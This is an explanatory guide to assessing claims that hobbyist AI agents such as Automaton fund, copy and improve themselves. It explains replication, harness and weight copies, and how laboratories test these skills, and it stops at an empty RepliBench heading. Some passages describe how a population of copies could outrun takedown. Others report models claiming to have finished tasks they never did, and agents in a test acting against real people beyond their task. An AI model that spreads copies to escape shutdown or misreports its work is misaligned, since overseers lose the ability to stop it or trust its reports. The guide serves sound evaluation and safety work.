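# How to assess hobbyist claims that AI agents replicate, fund or improve themselves

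## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to take actions as well as answer questions. Since 2023, hobbyists and small start-ups have announced agents that supposedly fund, copy or improve themselves without human help. On 17 February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen made all three claims about a program named Automaton, announcing it on X as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026), written for the crypto outlet Bankless, reproduces the post.

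Several conditions must hold for that sentence to be true. The agent's income, not counting its starting money or later top-ups, has to come from people outside the project and cover its computing bills. Its changes to itself have to make it measurably better at something. A copy has to keep running after the people around the original stop helping. "Without a human" has to include routine steps that a person usually handles, such as opening accounts and fixing crashes. Whether Automaton was the first matters least. Nobody can settle any of this from the post alone. Three days after it appeared, Christopher wrote that no one had yet verified whether the computing marketplace behind the project works at any meaningful scale.

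People argue past each other about such posts partly because they use a handful of words loosely, so the words come first.

### What an agent is made of

A language model takes in text and produces more text. What it learned in training sits in its weights, a file of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions of entries. Whoever holds the file, and has computers large enough, can run the model. But a model alone can't open a web page or send money. For that it needs a second program around it, which people in the field call a harness or scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the harness as the fixed part of an agent that is not weights: the standing instructions, the code that passes the model's requests to tools, and the supporting machinery. (In an agent that rewrites its own code, "fixed" holds only until the next rewrite.)

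The model and harness work in a loop, which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes. The harness sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the kinds of action available. The model writes some reasoning and then names an action. The harness reads that text, carries out the action on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the result to the history and sends the full history back to the model for the next round.

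The agent is the entire assembly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also requires in its definition that an agent pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". That range is wide, and most disputes over hobby projects concern cases within it.

An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up, pays for it and holds its accounts. Conway Research's *Automaton* had an operator, although its documentation contains the words "No human operator required". The same documentation describes a set-up routine in which a person enters a name, a first instruction and the creator's address, and it lists a command for adding money. In an interview two days after the post, Wen described loading $1,000 of server credits at a time and maxing out personal credit cards, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026).

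### Why an agent does not own the model it calls

Running a model at home is unrealistic for most hobbyists, as Christopher points out, so their agents usually call a hosted one. Each request travels over the internet to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose computers hold the weights, run the model and return text. The agent never receives the weights. It has a key to an account, and the company can cancel the key, raise the price or retire the model.

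Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made this objection to Wen within days. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports his argument that an agent running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's infrastructure is not sovereign. Even an agent with money in its own wallet can depend entirely on a supplier for its next step.

A supplier can also withdraw a model suddenly. Blockchain Commons, which campaigns for computing that users control themselves, says Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer to comply with a US national-security order. An agent built on either would have had to change models or stop. Changing models is often easy, which limits any one company's control over an agent, but the agent then depends on a different company.

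Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such releases as one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. An agent running its own copy of an open-weight model has no model supplier to cut it off, though whoever owns the machine it runs on still can.

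### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers had a name for the abilities Wen advertised well before 2026. Kinniment and colleagues, working at the evaluation group METR, called them autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. In their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into computing power;
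- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The phrase "to the extent" makes ARA a matter of degree, so a system can be strong on one item and very weak on another. The definition deliberately doesn't require a system to steal its weights from a guarded server, because METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or a theft. When a hobbyist uses an open-weight model, anyone can already download the weights, as they could after a leak.

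Other groups define self-replication differently. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats obtaining the weights from a controlled environment as one of four necessary capabilities, along with getting resources, deploying onto new machines and keeping hold of those machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) goes further and requires the agent to break into the target machine before copying itself there. The claim that a system can self-replicate may therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

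### Two things people call a copy

"Replicates" is the most ambiguous word in Wen's sentence because it could refer to a harness copy or a weight copy. A harness copy is a new instance of the agent program that still calls a model on someone else's computers. A weight copy includes the model and runs it on the new machine. A harness copy is like signing in to your film-streaming account on a second television, since both televisions lose access to the films if the company closes the account. A weight copy is like having the film on a disc with a player, which work without the account.

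*Personality self-replicators*, an Alignment Forum essay of March 2026, illustrates how different the two jobs are. It discusses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that, according to *Agents Unleashed*, the developer Peter Steinberger released to do things like manage calendars and summarise emails. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. In the essay's example, a user, Alice, tells her agent to copy itself. Overnight it rents a server on her account, installs the freely available program and transfers the text files. It then starts a second agent, which has the same personality and which Alice also pays for.

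The model's weights are much larger than the agent's files. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. That is a million times the size of the agent's files, even if history and notes have grown them to a megabyte. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits per second, the files take less than a second to send and the weights take more than nine days. Someone then has to supply hardware that can run the model.

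Formal definitions of self-replication tend to be strict. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys its weights, its code and its runtime environment (the supporting software the code needs) on other machines without human supervision. In Automaton's documentation, a parent agent creates a new workspace, funds the child's wallet and writes the child an instruction. The description of replication doesn't mention weights, so this appears to be a copy of the harness. That may be a real technical achievement, but it is a much smaller one than many readers of the post will have imagined.

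### Why replication counts as a danger

Turning off a known machine stops a misbehaving program running on it. But if the program has copied itself to unknown places under different accounts, stopping it means finding every copy, because a single one left running can start the spread again. The AI Security Institute imagines outcomes ranging from a very persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and argues for early detection because the result may be "especially difficult to reverse".

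Kinniment and colleagues also worried about the limits of testing. Evaluators can put a rough limit on the damage one agent could do in a short run, but they can't easily do so for thousands or millions of copies with years of running time. Those copies could spend their earnings on more copies, write themselves better harnesses or train more advanced successors. At that scale, even crude crime such as ransomware becomes serious.

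Whether a population of copies lasts depends on a race. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) writes the condition as

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

meaning that new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones. Some invented figures show how sharply this cuts. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average, and defenders take twenty days on average to find and stop any given copy. The population doubles about every two weeks. Shorten the twenty days to five, and it dies out.

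The danger therefore depends heavily on how quickly the agents can be taken down. *Personality self-replicators* lists who could act: hosting companies, model providers, payment services, and anyone who finds a security hole in the harness. They may not notice a quiet agent, though, because it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Model providers have an unusually powerful way to stop harness copies, but not weight copies. A provider that can recognise harness copies can cut off all those using its models at once, wherever they are running.

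The essay accordingly compares harness copies to computer viruses, which are costly and hard to eradicate but don't threaten civilisation. Its example is the Emotet malware, which was spreading again within a year after police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021. The essay ranks weight copies as far worse, arguing that a model able to steal and relaunch its own weights would be advanced enough for takeover to be a real risk. This ranking seems right for large commercial models whose weights are guarded, but it fits small open-weight models less well. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes by the same arithmetic, and copying a public file of that size doesn't require much intelligence. A weight copy of a weak model is hard to recall but may not be able to do very much.

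### Can it, and does it tend to?

A system's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensity, for abilities that undermine control, as how often and why a system uses them. A locksmith can open most of the front doors on a street, which is a capability, but the neighbours care more about how often the locksmith does so uninvited, which is a propensity.

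Experiments can measure what a model can do while deliberately ignoring what it would do if left alone. The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested sometimes refused a task, and the testers then replaced a sentence like "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. In one run, a simulated phishing attack, they did this ten times, for roughly 6% of the agent's actions. This is a sensible way to test capability, but it is worthless as evidence of how the model would behave without the edits.

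When a hobbyist builds an agent with a replication function and tells it to survive, and it makes a copy, the episode is at most evidence of capability, not evidence that language models have an urge to reproduce. The project may still be harmful, because the hobbyist has supplied the motive. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system could undermine human control because someone designs or instructs it to, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as a route to losing control.

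### From AutoGPT to Automaton

Automaton is one of a series of projects. In 2023, AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop on goals that users typed in, and ChaosGPT was a version instructed to destroy humanity. In 2024, posts on X by a chatbot called Truth Terminal helped make a joke cryptocurrency valuable. Spore.fun promised agents that would breed on blockchain-based computers. Automaton and Moltbook both appeared in early 2026. Moltbook was supposedly a social network for agents, but outsiders struggled to tell spontaneous posts from ones that people had prompted or faked.

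### The order of work

An assessor should start by writing down exactly what the announcement claims, since "replicates" alone can mean two very different things. The next step is to learn how laboratories and institutes test the same abilities, because without their stages and success rates there is nothing to compare a demonstration with. Before looking at the results, the assessor should establish which steps the agent took and which its operator took for it, as one unreported human step can explain an impressive outcome. The assessor can then check the money, the copying and the improvement, in that order, because an agent that cannot pay its bills will not keep its copies running for long, and improvement is the hardest of the three to measure.

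## Breaking a claim into parts that can be tested

"Earns its existence" is hard to prove wrong because it could mean almost anything. An automaton that once received a forty-cent tip has earned something. One that had a profitable Tuesday has earned its existence for a day. An assessor has to turn the phrase into a sentence that a bank statement or a log could contradict, and the same six questions work for earning, copying and improving:

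- What did the agent earn, copy or improve? A gift from the founder isn't income, and a copied harness isn't a copied model.
- What did it start with? An agent that inherits $10,000 or a popular X account has a head start that its copies won't have.
- Whose money and accounts did it use?
- How long did it go on?
- How many times did it work, and how many times did someone try?
- Compared with what? An agent that rewrites its code and then finishes more tasks may only have got easier tasks.

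People most often forget to ask about the number of attempts. Suppose a thousand agents start with $10 each and bet everything they have on five coin flips in a row. About 31 will end up with $320, and the rest will have nothing. The group has made no money, but someone who shows only the winners can present 31 wallets that each hold 32 times their starting money. This matters for Automaton because Wen, in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well, and mentioned prediction markets as one place where some had found profits.

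With invented dates and amounts, Wen's sentence might become three statements:

- Between 1 and 31 March, one named automaton began with $50, got nothing more from anyone connected with the project, and took in more from customers than it spent on models, servers and fees.
- In the same month it paid for a second automaton out of those earnings, and the second was still paying its own bills two weeks after someone switched off the first.
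- On 31 March it completed more of a fixed set of tasks than an untouched copy from 1 March, with the same model and the same budget.

Any of the three could be false while the others are true. Ideally, the announcer agrees to the wording before anyone looks at results, because otherwise an assessor can easily refute a claim that nobody made. If Wen meant only that some automatons sometimes cover part of their costs, that is a fair claim but a much smaller one.

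### A scale for each verb

Each statement is either true or false, but the evidence for it varies in strength, and announcements often blur the differences. They may say that an agent "can" do something because its code includes a function for it, or that it "does" something because it succeeded in one lucky run. Sorting the evidence into four grades makes these differences clear.

| Grade | Earn | Copy | Improve |
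|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | The program can receive and spend money | The program has a function that starts another agent | The program can edit its own files |
| Assisted | Outsiders paid, but a person found them, opened an account or topped up the balance | A copy ran, but a person supplied the server, the money or a repair | An edit raised a score, but a person suggested, chose or fixed it |
| Unassisted | In one complete run, outsiders' payments covered the bills and no person stepped in | One copy started and kept running with no person's help | The agent proposed, tested and kept one edit alone, and the edit raised a score |
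| Recurring | Agents do this for months, at a stated rate of success | Copies start further copies after the first operator has left | Several edits in a row add to the gain, on tasks new to the agent |

The coded grade requires only a dated copy of the source code and someone competent to read it. For the assisted grade, the announcer must produce the log and payment records of one run, with a list of what people did. The unassisted grade is much harder to establish because the announcer must show that nobody helped. The log must be unbroken from the first instruction to the last, and records of who logged in to the server, the wallet and every other account must cover the same hours. For the recurring grade, the announcer must report every run, including the failures, and someone unconnected with the project must get the same result.

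An agent's thousandth copy still counts as assisted if a person paid for every server. A claim also can't be graded higher than assisted if nobody recorded the human steps. Hobbyists seldom keep such records, so this rule will limit many of their claims to that grade. Assisted is still a respectable grade, and a laboratory should get the same one if its report leaves out its engineers' repairs.

### How Automaton is meant to work

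According to Conway Research's repository, the program creates an Ethereum wallet when someone first starts it. The wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys that lets whoever holds it send money from one address. The program signs in to Conway's service with the wallet instead of an email address and password, and receives an access key for buying servers and model calls. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens that their issuers aim to keep at one dollar. The wallet also serves as the agent's entry in a public registry on a blockchain. This entry proves that the same wallet key signed two messages, but a person could have been holding that key.

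After that, the program repeats the usual agent loop, which the project calls "think, act, observe". In each turn, the model receives the agent's identity, credit balance and history, and it can run commands, register domain names or send payments. Between turns, a scheduler called the "heartbeat" checks the agent's health and credit, even while the main loop sleeps.

How much the agent can do depends on its balance. With enough credit, it uses a leading model and wakes often. When credit runs low, the program switches it to a cheaper model, wakes it less often and drops less urgent tasks. When credit is lower still, the agent does as little as possible except look for income, and at zero it stops. This works like a prepaid phone, though the project's documentation describes it in grand terms ("It is physics"). The "survival pressure" consists of a number in the model's instructions and a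 forced change of model. The change works against the goal, because the agent gets a usually weaker model when it most needs to find a customer.

An automaton can also edit its own source code, install tools and change its schedule while running. The program logs each change, keeps the earlier version, limits how often changes happen and protects certain files. When an automaton does well, it is supposed to start and fund a child. Parent and child can exchange messages, and the program records which agent descends from which. Only profitable lines are meant to survive.

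Every child agent also inherits a written constitution of three ranked laws. First, it must never harm people, which includes deceiving them, stealing or breaking into systems. Second, it must support itself through honest work that others willingly pay for. Third, it must not deny what it is, though it may keep its plans from strangers. The first law outranks survival, so an agent that could keep running only through fraud is supposed to let itself stop. Christopher described the project's goal as survival by any means necessary, which is unfair to the constitution as written.

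However, the evidence shows only that the laws are written down. The documentation calls them immutable, but the licence lets anyone change the program, so a user can delete them before starting it. Even an intact constitution is only text that the model reads. The repository contains no results on whether a model obeys it with four cents left, which is a question about propensity.

### What anyone has shown

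The repository contains no income figures, no count of surviving child agents and no before-and-after scores. The only public evidence of outcomes appears to be Wen's own remarks and two user accounts, and no outsider has checked any of these.

In the interview, Wen described thousands of automatons continually checking GitHub, the site that hosts the code, for new versions, which is evidence that many people started the program. The server credits that Wen loaded and the agents used up are evidence that the agents spent Wen's money. Wen stayed vague about which agents had made money, arguing that an agent with a profitable trick would keep it secret, as a human trader would. That is a reasonable excuse for not publishing the trick, but it doesn't explain the lack of a total, which wouldn't reveal anyone's method. About three months after the project opened, SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*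 listed 4,524 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks, for it.

The most useful account is *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by a developer, vmxd, who read the code and found it good. It had a planner that splits goals into steps, messaging between parent and child agents, a working wallet, and tests against malicious commands. vmxd also reports the results another user posted on the project's page after running an automaton for 14 days. It completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model calls (about 14 cents a goal) and earned nothing. The goals had names like "Create live proposal batch #265" and "Compile prospect list", and the agent was writing sales material without having any customers.

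vmxd concludes that earning "was never an engineering problem", since a wallet doesn't bring customers. That seems too strong, because a better agent might find some, and one failed run can't show otherwise. Wen could also reply that most automatons were always going to fail. But the run does count against the plain reading of the announcement, in which a person downloads the program and it pays its way. It also shows why "goals completed" is a poor measure when the agent sets the goals.

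The other account, Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, presents its author as an automaton named Fortune Cat that had been running for more than 230 hours. Under a heading about revenue models that actually work, the post lists four models but doesn't say how much any of them earned. It gives the balance, about $7.61, but not the starting balance or who supplied it, so readers can't tell whether the agent had made money or was still spending what it had been given. The post ends by asking for tips, so it was also an attempt to earn money. Fortune Cat supposedly sends "distress signals" when its credit drops below ten cents, which makes little sense unless somebody might top it up.

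On copying, the Fortune Cat post reports 371 child agents, all of which had stopped running by the time of writing because of network faults, timeouts or lack of credit. If the figure is right, the function for starting children has worked hundreds of times. But the children were given jobs of four hours at most, and the post doesn't mention any of them earning enough to cover their own costs or starting children of their own. Launching short-lived helpers is much more ordinary than reproduction. The large count also settles little, because only the original agent remains.

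Neither account includes a test of improvement. The closest is Fortune Cat's claim that moving from GPT-4 to smaller models cut its model bills by about 90%. That would be an improvement only if the agent still did the same work as well as before, and the post has no figures on that. Automaton is in any case built to switch to a cheaper model when money runs short. The automatic upgrades that Wen described aren't self-improvement either, because people write the new versions. On 21 February 2026, for example, *Sandbox auto-provision* (vladimirwashere, 2026) proposed code to set up a server for automatons that lacked one.

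On this evidence, Automaton's spending clearly works, while its earning and self-improvement are both "coded". Its copying reaches "assisted" for harness copies, if Tiphis's account is accurate.

### What happens when a support goes away

Another way to test a claim of independence is to list what the agent relies on and imagine removing each item. Automaton relies on models that other companies run, Conway's own service, and money in its wallet.

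Losing one model would do little harm, because Conway's documentation lists four (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5) and the agent could switch to another. Without any model, the scheduler might keep running, but nothing would decide what the agent should do.

Losing Conway would be much worse, because it supplies the servers, the access to models and the domain names. Child agents don't reduce this risk, since in the standard design they run on the same service as their parent. A user can run the program on a home computer, but its model calls still go through Conway unless someone modifies the program. The service was also fragile at launch. It had no announced funding or company behind it, according to TBPN Digest, and in a note in the documentation, Wen mentions buying more servers to add capacity.

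OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, accepts cryptocurrency, so an automaton could in principle edit its own code to buy model access there from its wallet and rent a server elsewhere. That would be a real step towards independence, and a good thing to ask the project to demonstrate. No public account describes an automaton doing it.

Without income, the agent can run only until the money in its wallet runs out. At the 14-day run's spending rate of $2.80 a day, a gift of $100 would last about five weeks. No bank can close the wallet, but the company that issues USDC, the stablecoin Fortune Cat uses, can freeze the coins at any address.

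### The argument over "Web 4.0"

Wen called this Web 4.0, an internet whose main users are AI agents. In the essay that ChainCatcher summarises, Wen argues that the best AI systems are already capable enough, but are held back because a person has to log in, hand over a password or approve a payment at each step. The web's designers reserved an error code for "payment required" decades ago, but hardly anyone used it. A recent standard called x402 revives it so that one program can pay another directly. Wen thinks that if agents no longer need a person at each step, they will come to outnumber people as the cost of running models falls. Wen admits that agents might waste users' money or manipulate platforms on a large scale, but concludes that it is safer to build them in the open, where people can watch, than in private.

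Vitalik Buterin's reply on 19 February opened with "Bro, this is wrong", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. Part of the reply was about whether the claim was true, since the agents depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of it was about the direction AI should take. Buterin objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, which EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains as the length of the loop between what people value and what an AI decides. A longer loop lets a system go further in pursuit of the wrong thing before anyone corrects it. In Buterin's view, the result for now is "slop" instead of useful work, but with much more powerful AI it could be an irreversible disaster. CryptoRank adds that Buterin made the same distinction in January 2025, between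 AI as a new form of self-replicating life and AI as "mecha suits for the human mind". Buterin expects rapid progress whatever anyone does, and so thinks the task is to choose its direction, not to speed it up.

This objection stands even if a demonstration fails, and it would be more pressing if one succeeded. At least the part about slop can be tested now, and the 14-day run fits it very well. Anyone who had read the agent's output each evening would probably have stopped it long before the 265th batch of proposals.

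Wen's argument from openness is the strongest on the other side, and it is partly right, since vmxd could judge the engineering only because the code was public. But Wen published the design and kept the results vague, and a watching community would need the results. Publication also gives the design to people who don't want the constitution. Christopher reports that the developer Nader Dabit defended the project on different grounds, arguing that crypto has usually advanced because somebody released something strange before others understood it. Christopher partly agreed with each, and wanted more such experiments but in controlled settings. Controlled settings also seem better for the evidence, since they would produce the access records that the unassisted grade requires.

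### The case that such agents are near

A month after Wen's post, four researchers at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, described the idea in a paper. *Self-Sovereign Agent* defines such an agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by getting and spending its own resources, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. The agent has four properties. It works without real-time supervision, it covers its own costs without a fixed sponsor, it can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it adapts when conditions change.

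The paper arranges these into levels. A Level 1 agent uses tools, but a sponsor pays for it and can switch it off. At Level 2 it covers its own costs. At Level 3 it also survives the loss of any one machine by starting new instances faster than others remove them. At Level 4 it can also change its own methods, test the changes and undo the bad ones. The condition for Level 2 is

$$E[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

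where the left side is expected revenue over some period and the right side adds up the costs of model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In the 14-day run the left side came to zero, and the first cost alone was $39.26.

The levels are easy to confuse with the grades above. The levels describe what an agent can do, and the grades describe how well anyone has shown it. Automaton, for example, is designed to reach Level 4, but there is evidence only for Level 1.

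The paper's main argument is that such agents are near because their parts already exist and only need to be joined. Programs can hold wallets, rent servers and buy model calls with cryptocurrency, and software teams already test and reverse updates automatically. On income, the paper cites studies of trading agents, a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made around $200 in a week, and the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects. The LinkedIn agent made about ten cents a post before costs, but the figures cover only one week and come from its builder.

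The benchmark is better evidence. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, and newer models have since done much better. It is no longer plausible that agents can't do work worth paying for. But the benchmark gives agents projects that clients have already commissioned, so it doesn't test whether they can find clients, which is where the automaton in the 14-day run got stuck. Buyers can be very scarce. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself* found that the median listing on the x402 payment network made two cents a month in August 2026.

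*Self-Sovereign Agent* concedes much of this. It notes that most benchmarks set one isolated task at a time, that platforms ban automated accounts, that strangers can trick an agent into sending them money, and that a strategy that makes money one month may not the next. Conway also joined the parts, and Christopher observed at the time that none of them was new. So the paper's argument suggests that such agents are possible fairly soon, and better models make them more likely, but the only detailed report of the parts running together describes a failure at Level 2.

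The paper addresses the objection that cloud companies and governments will stop such agents. It argues that central control affects how common they are but not whether they exist, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This argument is persuasive about servers but less so about models. The copies in the paper are harness copies, because they carry keys, memory and instructions to a new machine but still pay a model service to run the model. A handful of model companies could therefore make it very hard for them to operate. The paper also responds to the objection that a few agents wouldn't matter by pointing to early malware and botnets, which also began on the fringe.

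The paper gives two reasons why people would build an agent they couldn't control. Some will do it as an experiment, and independence from any one platform protects profits. Each copy of the agent could keep its own earnings, share a wallet with the other copies and the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax. The paper predicts that the two arrangements that pay the developer will come first. If so, someone will be living off the income of the earliest agents called "self-sovereign". That case suits the paper's legal proposals, which would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds and keep the people who profit from it liable for the harm it does.

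## How laboratories and institutes test the component skills

The case for self-sustaining agents rests largely on the claim that the component skills already exist. Laboratories and government institutes have tested these skills since 2023, mostly one at a time, and have published success rates that an assessor can compare with a hobbyist's demonstration. A component test covers a single skill that replication would need, such as renting a server, while an end-to-end test requires the agent to complete every step in one run. Component tests are cheaper to run, and assessors can use them to distinguish between weak agents that would all score zero on an end-to-end test.

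### How testers build an evaluation

Testers begin with a threat model, a concrete description of how the harm would come about. In the usual replication scenario, an agent obtains its weights, gets money, rents a machine, starts a copy there and keeps the copy running. The AI Security Institute (AISI) turned this scenario into tests by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to find how a complicated system could fail. The analyst writes the final event at the top of a page, asks what would have to happen first, and then asks the same about each answer. For example, renting a server might require an account, and the account might require a phone number. AISI kept dividing the steps until each was small enough to set as a task.

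Each task then needs a scoring rule, preferably one that a program can apply. "Send a Bitcoin payment" is easy to score because the program can check whether the payment arrived. The result needs checking because AISI found models reporting that they had finished tasks on which they had taken no action. Open-ended tasks are harder to score. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, an Alignment Forum post from 2024, points out that automatic scoring usually requires the agent to submit answers at fixed points, which reveals too much if the hard part is deciding what to do. Using a second language model as the judge is also risky, because it may be unable to solve the problems it is grading.

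The tests run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which AISI fills with imitation payment companies and cloud providers where it can. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of tests from Google DeepMind, gives the agent access to the real web. By default, a person approves every step so that the agent doesn't send spam or delete files, but this makes testing slow. Imitations also have a drawback, as some models detected the simulation and refused to continue.

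Even professional testers can lose control of an agent that has real internet access. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs live. A hobbyist who gives an agent a funded wallet and an open connection may have none of these precautions.

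Testers also have to get the best performance they can from the model, which is called elicitation. They may improve the harness, rewrite the instructions, allow more computing time or train the model further. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two weeks of work on the harness for its cyber tests, which raised the success rate by nearly ten percentage points with the same underlying model. The better harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that an unimproved harness needed. AISI warns that its scores may be too low, because it often can't retrain the models it tests and doesn't always build a special harness for them.

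A hobbyist who has spent three months tuning one agent for one job may legitimately beat an institute's score on that job, and an assessor shouldn't dismiss the result merely because a famous laboratory scored lower with the same model. But the tuning may not carry over to any other job.

Testers run each task several times because the same agent, given identical instructions, can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI normally makes ten attempts.

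### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

METR, then named ARC Evals, ran the first substantial tests of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in 2023. Most benchmarks of the time used short, self-contained questions, which were poor tests of whether a program can sustain itself on the internet. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents and gave them 12 tasks, including the wallet and phishing tasks mentioned earlier. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. METR warned that the tests couldn't rule out ARA in the next generation of models, and that further training might produce much better agents even from the existing ones.

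Google ran related tests on its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023), the company's technical report, says that agents using them were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a full set under the name "self-proliferation". The ten tasks in the Inspect Evals version are:

- setting up email;
- installing a language model;
- installing a web agent;
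- setting up a Bitcoin wallet;
- tracking an employee;
- building a product;
- getting a celebrity's endorsement;
- making a model run more efficiently;
- distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs;
- implementing a research paper.

Only a few of these involve copying. The others are closer to making money, manipulating people or improving a model, so a score on the whole set measures something broader than replication.

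DeepMind tested each task in up to three ways. The agent first tried the whole task. If it never succeeded, the testers divided the task into milestones and tried each one separately, starting the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones. If it failed a milestone ten times out of ten, a human expert helped it through and the testers measured the help. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, reported these results for three Google models:

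| Model | Whole tasks passed | Tasks with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed more than half the milestones, including all of them on two tasks, but never completed a whole task from start to finish. Gemma 2 failed even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. In OpenAI's ARA tests, GPT-4o also completed some substeps but scored 0% on the full tasks across 100 trials. These results are too old to judge an agent built in 2026, but newer results are still worth checking for the same gap between completing steps and completing whole tasks.

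### Do milestones give the right answer?

The milestone method estimates the chance of completing a task by multiplying the chances of its stages:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

Here $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is the chance of passing the second milestone after passing the first. The advantage shows up when success is rare. If an agent passes each stage of a two-stage task 5% of the time, it completes the task in 0.25% of runs, so a tester who makes 100 full runs has a 78% chance of seeing no success. Testing each stage 100 times estimates the completion rate with about 9.5 times lower variance, for roughly the same amount of computation.

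The disadvantage of the milestone method is that the tester decides in advance how the agent must do the job. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked the method on tasks easy enough to measure directly, with 100 runs of each. The estimates were good when the agent had to pass every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the true success rate was outside the method's margin of error on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were generally too low because agents had found other routes. In a safety test, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it may lead testers to clear a dangerous system.

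### Measuring human help in bits

DeepMind's third method puts a number on how much help an agent needed. At each step the model proposes 16 possible actions, and the testers sort them from the most to the least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and picks the first that would make progress. If that is action number $i$, the help costs

$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big) \text{ bits.}$$

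A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing the model's first suggestion counts as one bit, the second as about 2.6 and the sixteenth as about 8.1. This is sensible because an agent that needs someone to point to its second-best idea is closer to managing alone than one whose good idea is at the bottom of the list.

The total doesn't translate into a chance of success. Even a perfect suggestion adds one bit, so an agent that gets 20 steps right without help still accumulates 20 bits. DeepMind's conversion would give that agent about one chance in a million of finishing. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the converted figures showed little relation to how often agents succeeded. For one task that an agent solved in 20% of runs, the conversion gave a chance of roughly zero.

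*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* proposes fixing this by having the expert count how many of the proposed actions would make progress. If 12 of 16 would, the agent probably gets past that step about three-quarters of the time. On a debugging task with a true success rate of 30%, this method estimated 29.8% and the bits method 5%. On another task with a true rate of 20%, it estimated 8%, which was still much closer than the bits method's estimate.

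An assessor could use either version on a hobby demonstration if the operator saved the agent's state and the same model is still available. The assessor would return to each point where a person stepped in, ask the model for 16 possible next actions and check whether any would have worked. Suppose an operator helped four times. At two of those points the model's first suggestion would have worked, at another its fourth would have, and at the last none of the 16 would have. The help adds up to more than 14 bits, but the last point matters more than the total because the operator did something there that the agent probably couldn't do.

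Choosing which run to publish is also a form of help. In the earlier example of a thousand agents betting on five coin flips, about one in 32 won every time. The person who picks out a winner after the run has ended supplies five bits of information, since $\log_2 32 = 5$.

Some help doesn't belong in the total. If the operator shows a passport to open an account, no list of better suggestions would have replaced it. An assessor should therefore list money, identity documents and existing accounts separately.

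### RepliBench

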